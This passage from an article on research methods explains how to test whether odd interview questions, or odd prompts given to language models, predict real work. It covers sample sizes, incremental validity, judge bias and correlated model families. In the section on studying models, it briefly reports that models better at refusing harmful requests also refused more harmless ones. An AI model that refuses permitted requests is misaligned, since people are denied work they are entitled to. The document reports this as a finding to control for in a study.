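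### How many people the study needs

The number of people needed to detect a correlation *r* is approximately

((1.96 + 0.84) / *z*)² + 3, where *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)).

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the true correlation is zero. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of size *r*. For a correlation of .30, *z* is .310 and the study needs about 85 people. Halving the correlation to .15 lowers *z* to .151 and roughly quadruples the number needed, to about 350.

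The 350 people are hires whose performance the firm has measured, so a firm that hires one applicant in five would have to test about 1,750 applicants. The number needed also depends on the correlation the researchers would observe, which is lower when managers disagree. If the odd questions would correlate .15 with perfectly measured performance and one manager's ratings have a reliability of .65, the observed correlation would be about .12, and the study would need about 535 people. Averaging two managers' ratings would reduce that to about 440, and would probably cost less than hiring and following another 95 people.

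A study of 350 people could also support the critics. If it found a correlation of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −.105 to .105. That would narrowly rule out the correlations of .11 and above that the U.S. Department of Labor considers potentially useful. A study of 50 people couldn't rule them out, because its interval would extend to about .28.

Few employers hire 350 people for the same job, so several would probably have to use the same questions and combine their results. The US government's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* set no minimum sample size for such a study. Under the guidelines, employers should base the size on the test, the available sample and the employment situation, and may group jobs that involve substantially the same work.

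The 1978 guidelines are losing official support. NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* (2026) describes a June 2026 Justice Department opinion that the guidelines' approach to validation was inconsistent with the Civil Rights Act. The next month, the government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its rules, though federal agencies must still use job-related hiring procedures. The EEOC also planned to rescind its part of the guidelines, and the National Law Review reported that the agency expected to take final action in November. Employers can still use the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), which the American Psychological Association approved as an authoritative document on hiring tests.

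### Whether odd questions improve on the other tests

Even a clear correlation with performance wouldn't justify using the odd questions unless they also had incremental validity. If two tests correlate *r*₁ and *r*₂ with performance and *r*₁₂ with each other, the best weighted combination of them correlates

*R* = √((*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2*r*₁*r*₂*r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²))

with performance. Take a structured interview at .42 and an odd question at .15. If they correlate .30 with each other, *R* is .421, almost no better than the interview alone. If they are uncorrelated, *R* is .446. By Schmidt and Hunter's method, a firm that hires the top 30% of applicants would raise average output by 23.4% with the interview alone and by 24.8% with the better combination, compared with hiring at random.

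The overlap matters because an odd question that correlates .30 with the interview would be expected to correlate .126 with performance (.30 times the interview's own correlation of .42), even if it measured nothing useful that the interview missed. Only validity above .126 is new information. When tests overlap heavily, a valid test can even get a negative weight. Sackett and colleagues calculated the best weights for a set of six tests, including a situational judgment test, which asks candidates how they would handle problems at work. That test correlates .26 with job performance on its own, but its weight was −.13.

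Their figures also suggest that odd questions are unlikely to add much to a good set of tests. Removing the ability test from the six lowered the combined correlation with performance from .61 to .56. With the older validity estimates, the same change lowered it from .66 to .46. If a complete ability test adds only .05 to five other tests, an hour of puzzles that measures ability less well will probably add less, unless the puzzles also measure something else that matters at work.

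The hiring study could test whether the odd questions improve predictions of job performance. The researchers would first predict performance from the ability test, interview and work sample, then add the odd questions and measure the improvement. If the interview were the only other test, detecting an increase in the correlation with performance from .42 to .446 would take about 280 people, so a study of 350 would be large enough. Detecting an increase from .42 to .421 would take about 10,000, but a gain that small wouldn't matter to employers.

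The results would support defenders of odd questions if adding them to job-relevant tests improved predictions of performance by more than chance would explain, and by enough to justify an extra hour of each candidate's time. They would support critics if they ruled out an improvement that large, even if the odd questions correlated with performance on their own.

### A study of language models

The equivalent study for models needs odd prompts, an index of general ability and some real work tasks. The tester could write 40 secret prompts, ten of each kind, and run each one five times on every model. The nonsense questions should come with similar questions that make sense, to catch models that object to everything. Similarly, Desai and colleagues found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests in safety tests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The tester should also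 drop prompts that every good model handles well, much as Desai and colleagues excluded benchmarks on which the best model was barely ahead of the median one.

To measure performance on real work, a company could pick 40 tasks at random from jobs its staff finished in the past few months. Random selection matters because testers tend to use whatever is at hand, and *EvalSafetyGap* reports that 27% of the reviewed benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience samples. Professionals would grade the results without knowing which model produced them. Testing 30 models with two graders per result would require 2,400 gradings, or over a year of one person's full-time work if each takes an hour. If a set of odd prompts ranked the models in nearly the same order, using those prompts instead would save a lot of money.

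The tester should avoid using the same model to judge both the absurd prompts and the job-relevant work. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks' rankings agreed more closely if both relied on a model judge, and that this mattered more than whether the benchmarks claimed to measure the same concept. Scores for pelicans and business reports could therefore correlate just because the judge favors a particular style. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

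All the models should be released within about three months of each other, so that general progress can't create the correlation. The tester should also decide in advance which models to include, and keep to those a buyer would seriously consider, since adding weak ones would inflate the correlation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports a link between model size and the general factor. Anyone who thinks the prompts measure reasoning should therefore check whether the correlation holds among models of similar size, where companies publish sizes, though a buyer who just wants good work doesn't need this check.

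The study should report the score on every prompt and task, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends for benchmarks generally. Other researchers could then check whether two or three unusual prompts produced the whole correlation.

As in hiring, the odd prompts also have to add to the information the buyer already has. Suppose the general index correlates .80 with the quality of the work, the odd prompts correlate .60 with it, and the two correlate .70 with each other. Together they would correlate .802 with quality, so a buyer who has the index would gain almost nothing from the prompts. The prompts could still be useful when a model has just come out and doesn't have an index score yet.

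### Why thirty models count as fewer

If a study of 30 models found a correlation of .50 between scores on odd prompts and the quality of real work, the 95% confidence interval would run from .17 to .73. At the lower end, the scores would account for about 3% of the differences in quality, and at the upper end for more than half. The study would show that a connection probably exists, but not whether it is strong enough to be useful.

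Even that interval is too narrow if several of the models come from one family, because the calculation assumes that the models are independent. A company may build several models from the same base and train them on much of the same data, so they may all be unusually good at drawing in code for the same reason.

Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 language models and found that they tended to make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company, were of similar size or had the same underlying design.

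Models from different companies may still be connected, though. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, and found correlations of .74 to .82 between their errors, compared with a usual figure of .1 to .3 that it gives for human forecasters. Shared mistakes are a reason to doubt that models from different companies are fully independent, although they don't necessarily distort the correlation between two tests.

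Suppose the 30 models come from ten families of three, and family accounts for 70% of the variation in scores on both the odd prompts and the work. By a standard approximation, the study then provides as much information as one with about 15 independent models (30 / (1 + 2 × .7 × .7)). The confidence interval around a correlation of .50 widens to roughly −.02 to .81, so the study can no longer rule out zero.

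Desai and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole families. The tester repeatedly draws a set of families at random, in which a family can appear more than once or not at all, and recalculates the correlation for each set. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results give a confidence interval that allows for family resemblance. With only about ten families, even this interval is rough. If companies don't disclose how their models are related, the tester could estimate the relationships with a method borrowed from genetics. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) used it in *PhyloLM* to build family trees for 156 models by comparing their outputs, and the trees largely matched the known relationships.

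Narrowing the interval to between about .4 and .6 would take more than 200 independent models, far more than come out in three months. The tester could repeat the study every three months with new prompts and average the correlations. The added models would help less than independent ones, because many would come from the same companies each time. One study might be enough to show that a set of prompts is nearly useless or remarkably good, but confirming anything in between will probably take years of results.

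### Testing the claim about creativity

If odd questions measure creativity, they should predict original work better than routine work. An advertising agency could test this by scoring each new employee on both. One group of judges would rate the originality of the employee's campaign ideas without knowing who wrote them, and another would check the accuracy of routine documents such as budgets and schedules.

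Suppose the odd questions correlate .30 with originality and .10 with accuracy on routine work, and the two outcomes correlate .30 with each other. Detecting the difference between the first two correlations would take about 260 people. The judges also have to rate both outcomes about equally reliably. If the odd questions had a true correlation of .25 with each outcome, but the reliability of the ratings was .80 for accuracy and .50 for originality, the observed correlations would be .22 and .18. The odd questions would then seem to predict accuracy slightly better than originality, only because originality is harder to rate.

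If the odd questions and the ability test both predict original work better than routine work, and adding the odd questions doesn't improve the ability test's predictions, the result is not evidence of a separate creative ability.

The same test could use models, with requests for campaign ideas as the original work and expense claims as the routine work. Judges should see several models' answers to the same request side by side, because an idea that looks original on its own may be one that most models produce. If the odd prompts correlated .70 with the original work and .40 with the routine work, and the two kinds of work correlated .60, the tester would need about 46 independent models to detect the difference.

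### What each result would justify

| Result | What it would justify in hiring | What it would justify in choosing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Odd questions correlate strongly with general ability but don't improve on the other tests | Using them only if no proper ability test is available | A quick first look on release day, before an index score is available |
| They predict real work and clearly improve on the other tests | Keeping them, with the same scoring guide, and repeating the study at another firm | Adding them to the work tests and keeping the prompts secret |
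| They predict original work better than routine work, and the ability test doesn't | Using them to hire designers or advertising writers, and describing them as a measure of creativity | Using them to choose a model for creative work |
| Scores are repeatable but unrelated to ability or work | Dropping them | Keeping them only for a skill the buyer needs, such as drawing in code |
| The correlation with work is near zero, and the confidence interval excludes useful values | Dropping them, and accepting the critics' view of these questions for this kind of job | Treating the answers as entertainment |
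| The confidence interval includes both zero and useful values | No conclusion until more firms add their results | No conclusion until the tester has repeated the study with new models |
| The correlation disappears when the tester uses fresh questions | Replacing the leaked questions and starting again | Ignoring scores on the public prompt |
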